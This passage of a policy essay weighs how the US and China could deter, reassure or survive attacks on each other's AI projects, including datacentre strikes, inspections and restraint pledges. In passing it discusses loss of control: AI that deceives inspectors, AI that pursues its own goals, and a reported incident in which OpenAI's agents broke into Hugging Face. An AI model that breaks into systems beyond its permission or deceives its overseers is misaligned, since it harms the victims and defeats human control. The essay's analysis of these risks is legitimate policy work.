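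The risk of war also depends on the kind of attack. *Against racing to AGI* describes how an enforcer could lose its milder options. A well-funded AI project could use large numbers of AI agents to fix flaws in its software, and AI-driven surveillance could catch spies and saboteurs. If these defences worked, the enforcer could no longer start with a quiet warning and would have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles. The paper gives the example of a government that considers bombing a datacentre to keep its threat credible. The government wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced model there, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work.

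Even imperfect defences against hacking could make deterrence unstable. This would happen if hacking did too little damage to one especially frightening project, or if one of the states involved was bad at hacking. AI probably still helps attackers more than defenders, so this instability may be some way off. But a government that expects it has another reason to act early.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons why a missile strike on a datacentre might lead to a wider war. Governments can't count AI systems as they count missiles, so each could overestimate its own strength. One side might not know that hackers had already disabled some of its forces. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a state that was losing ground might hand part of its nuclear launch decision to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.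 The fighting could also start in Taiwan, if the attacker tried to cut off the supply of new chips.

None of these steps is inevitable. Mueller notes that wars between states have been exceptional for 80 years, and that leaders tend to avoid risks they know to be large. China's leaders might prefer to let an American project go ahead, so that the United States does the expensive work and they can steal the results and put them to use faster. In that case, bombing the project would be counterproductive. Giving up the threat would not remove the danger either, because an unrestrained race also makes nuclear escalation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* reaches no conclusion about which of the two is riskier.

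### Measures to keep the standoff steady

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that MAIM could unravel into a wider conflict, and they offer a set of measures to prevent this.

| Measure | What it should prevent | Can one state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| An escalation ladder known to all | A target mistaking a limited attack for the start of a war | Partly |
| Datacentres far from cities | Civilian deaths | Yes |
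| More ways to attack by computer | A resort to missiles | Yes |
| No fortified datacentres | Fear that a rival is preparing a bid for dominance | No |
| Inspections that clear ordinary AI services | Attacks on harmless sites | No |
| Joint off-switches | The need for an attack | No |

Washington could publish its own escalation ladder at any time, but the ladder would prevent a misunderstanding only if Beijing read it the same way. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could help. But the ladder works poorly for secret cyberattacks. Training runs often go wrong on their own, as Hendrycks and his co-authors point out, so a target may not notice that its rival has escalated.

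Putting datacentres in remote places copies the Cold War practice of keeping missile silos away from large cities. It would save lives if an attack came, but it would also make an attack easier to order, because the attacker would kill fewer people and might expect a weaker response. Mueller mentions the opposite approach, in which a state places likely targets near civilians so that an attack on them looks more likely to escalate. Governments have to choose between making an attack less likely and making it less deadly, and few would want to defend the first choice to people living near the datacentres.

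The rule against fortification draws on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences to two sites each, later one, so that neither could hope to attack and then block the retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to reach similar understandings not to bury or armour large datacentres. They think burial is a bad idea anyway, because building underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and make later expansion very hard. If so, states would give up little by promising not to do it, and the promise would mainly calm rumours.

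The comparison with the 1972 treaty has two weak points. Satellites could verify that treaty because missile defences needed huge radars, but they cannot detect better passwords or more careful hiring, which both countries need to keep out thieves. Mazarr raises a deeper objection, that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. A ban on fortification would protect each side's ability to attack first instead of its ability to retaliate.

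Inspections would let states tell a dangerous project from a datacentre that only runs chatbots, so an enforcer could leave the datacentre alone. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused. States signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia a year later, and China never joined.

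Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI could inspect the sites. An AI would read the code at a site and report only whether the site was making a forbidden model, whereas a human inspector might accidentally learn or leak secrets. But each government would have to trust an inspector that the other might have tampered with. And if the worry is that advanced AI will deceive people, it seems unwise to rely on an AI's report.

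The measures that would make an attack unnecessary all require the United States and China to cooperate, and so far neither has offered to open its datacentres, leave them unfortified or share control of an off-switch. The measures a state can take alone would limit the damage from an attack or allow a milder one.

### Why the promise matters as much as the threat

In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to make it abandon its conquests in Asia. The threat to Japan's economy was credible, but Japanese leaders thought giving in would reduce their country to a minor power dependent on American goodwill, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor. Mueller cites Japan as a case of strategic desperation, and suggests that Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race decisively might feel similarly desperate.

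States also remember what happened to others that complied. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea said that year that the bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it.

*Against racing to AGI* sets out payoffs that show how much trust a state would need before it held back. Each country gets 5 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

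5q > 3q + (1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above one third. On these numbers, even a fairly suspicious government should hold back.

The paper uses its numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the result is sensitive to their values. The payoff of 5 for mutual restraint includes the benefits of working together on safety. If it were 4, q would have to be above one half for holding back to be better than racing. An earlier version of the table in the same paper leaves out those benefits and puts the payoff at 3, in which case holding back is never better than racing, even for a country that fully trusts its rival. Assurance therefore has to give a state something for complying, such as access to chips or a share in safety research, as well as a promise not to attack.

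### What the leader could promise

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call this restraint and find that most of the usual ways of showing good faith work badly.

A state can't prove its sincerity by spending money, because an aggressive state would spend it too. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 10 to a peaceful America, and 110 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate everyone afterwards. The aggressive America would be even more willing to pay any price the peaceful one would pay, so China learns nothing from the payment. Public promises are little better, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it.

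Escrow is more promising. The United States would hand over valuable assets and lose them if it broke its word. In the example, it would have to deposit more than 100 to change an aggressive government's mind. But the gains from dominance might be far larger than any deposit a government could afford, and a country that dominated the world might take the deposit back.

The most complete reassurance would be AI that can't, or reliably won't, help its owner dominate other countries. Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave, but at present users can often get models to do things their developers have forbidden. China would also have to be sure that no secret model existed without the restriction, and that the restricted model wouldn't help build an unrestricted successor. A guarantee that lasted from one generation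 of models to the next would make AI harder to correct, so reassuring China this way could increase the risk that people lose control of AI.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what will happen. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get there first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use its power to crush China. The chance of disaster is 12.5 per cent. If American restraint cut the last figure to 20 per cent, the total would fall to 5 per cent, which might be too low to justify an attack. The reassurance would only have to last until China expected to catch up.

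Patell and Guest leave aside a different commitment, a promise not to race at all. It has the large advantage that inspectors can check it by counting chips and finding out whether a training run is going on, whereas nobody can inspect what a future president will do with overwhelming power. Rivals can also still punish the leader for cheating as long as it hasn't built the more powerful system.

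The leader would have to give something up first, in view of its rival, to be believed. The United States could open its own largest datacentres to inspection, halt its next big run for three months, and offer to extend the halt if China did the same. If the American lead is a year, as Trump says, the United States would still be nine months ahead even with China carrying on. Kennedy did something like this in June 1963, when he announced that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban less than two months later. Kennedy risked little, however, because atmospheric tests were easy to detect.

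The closest example of such a step today is Anthropic's six-week delay, but Anthropic can't speak for the U.S. government. Trump has said the United States won't slow down, and tighter chip controls would make any pause look self-serving to Beijing. An offer to relax some controls in return for inspections would be more convincing, but it would also help China catch up faster if the deal failed.

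### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one, when no state knows what the others have. Steps one state takes for its own safety then look threatening to others, who assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival was likely to interpret their moves.

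Kreps's argument requires progress to be open as well as fast, with published test results and visible figures for chips and energy use. Openness is difficult because a race gives each side a reason to keep its best ideas secret, and Kreps accepts that a country that opens up alone could put itself at a disadvantage. Events in 2026 also did little to support her case. In 2025 she expected AGI to be 15 to 30 years away. A year later OpenAI's president said he believed his company had reached it, but left users to judge for themselves, so it may be unclear who has AGI even after it arrives.

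On the fear of losing control, Kreps discusses AI that makes mistakes, and suggests that armed forces test their systems early and agree on how to respond to errors. She doesn't discuss AI that pursues its own goals. Speed is a serious drawback in dealing with that danger because, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Miles Brundage, who argues against Kreps in the same volume, describes companies already cutting corners. By 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did.

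### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Mueller looks at the problem from the side of the state that fears an attack on its AI projects. That state can protect the projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival and reward it for holding back. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can target whatever the defender left exposed. The threat of retaliation relies on forces the United States already has, but it won't deter a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the rival holds back.

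The three approaches can undermine one another. A country can't both harden its datacentres and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Mueller therefore favours steps that help in one way without doing harm in another, such as getting better at tracing cyberattacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. This advice is sensible and easy for a government to follow, but AI companies have a reason to exaggerate, since they want to impress investors, and their claims get much more attention than the government's.

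His framework does little about loss of control, since it is meant to stop states from attacking each other. He sets aside the possibility that AI might take over weapons and start a war, which he calls unlikely and avoidable in the near term in a footnote. But he recommends talks with China on reducing AI risks, which could include this one.

Frelinger and Mueller turned the first of these approaches into a strategy in April 2026. Under "AGI Rideout", the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as they change. The strategy aims to keep the country safe from disaster whatever course the race takes, and to leave its leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. If it worked, a rival's breakthrough would be less frightening, so Washington would have less reason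 to resort to bombing. But it wouldn't give researchers more time to work out how to keep AI under control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete".

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", goes further towards filling this gap. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather as much intelligence as it could, keep up with the other in AI, and prepare its whole society for disruption. The proposal fits his view that AI will improve gradually and bring many separate dangers.

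Some of Mazarr's recommendations conflict. He wants the United States to conceal parts of its AI industry and also to know as much as possible about China's. If both countries followed his advice and hid successfully, each would know less about the other, and the fears that could lead to war would return. A promise not to attack would help only if each side believed it despite knowing less. Hardening would support the promise by making an attack less tempting, which MAIM can't do.

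Unlike AGI Rideout, Mazarr's plan explicitly covers loss of control. It includes monitoring for early signs and a broad effort to keep AI systems under human direction. Early in 2026, he predicted that a series of dangerous incidents might begin within months, some of them caused by AI acting on its own. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Better cybersecurity and backup systems would limit the harm from incidents of that size.

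These measures would give much less protection against an AI that people couldn't stop. Both countries would still be investing heavily to keep up with each other, so neither would slow down to make such an AI less likely. If one appeared in China, it might be running on chips that the Chinese government had dispersed and protected, and that the United States had promised not to attack. The promise would need an exception for that emergency, and the two governments would have to agree in advance on how to recognise it.
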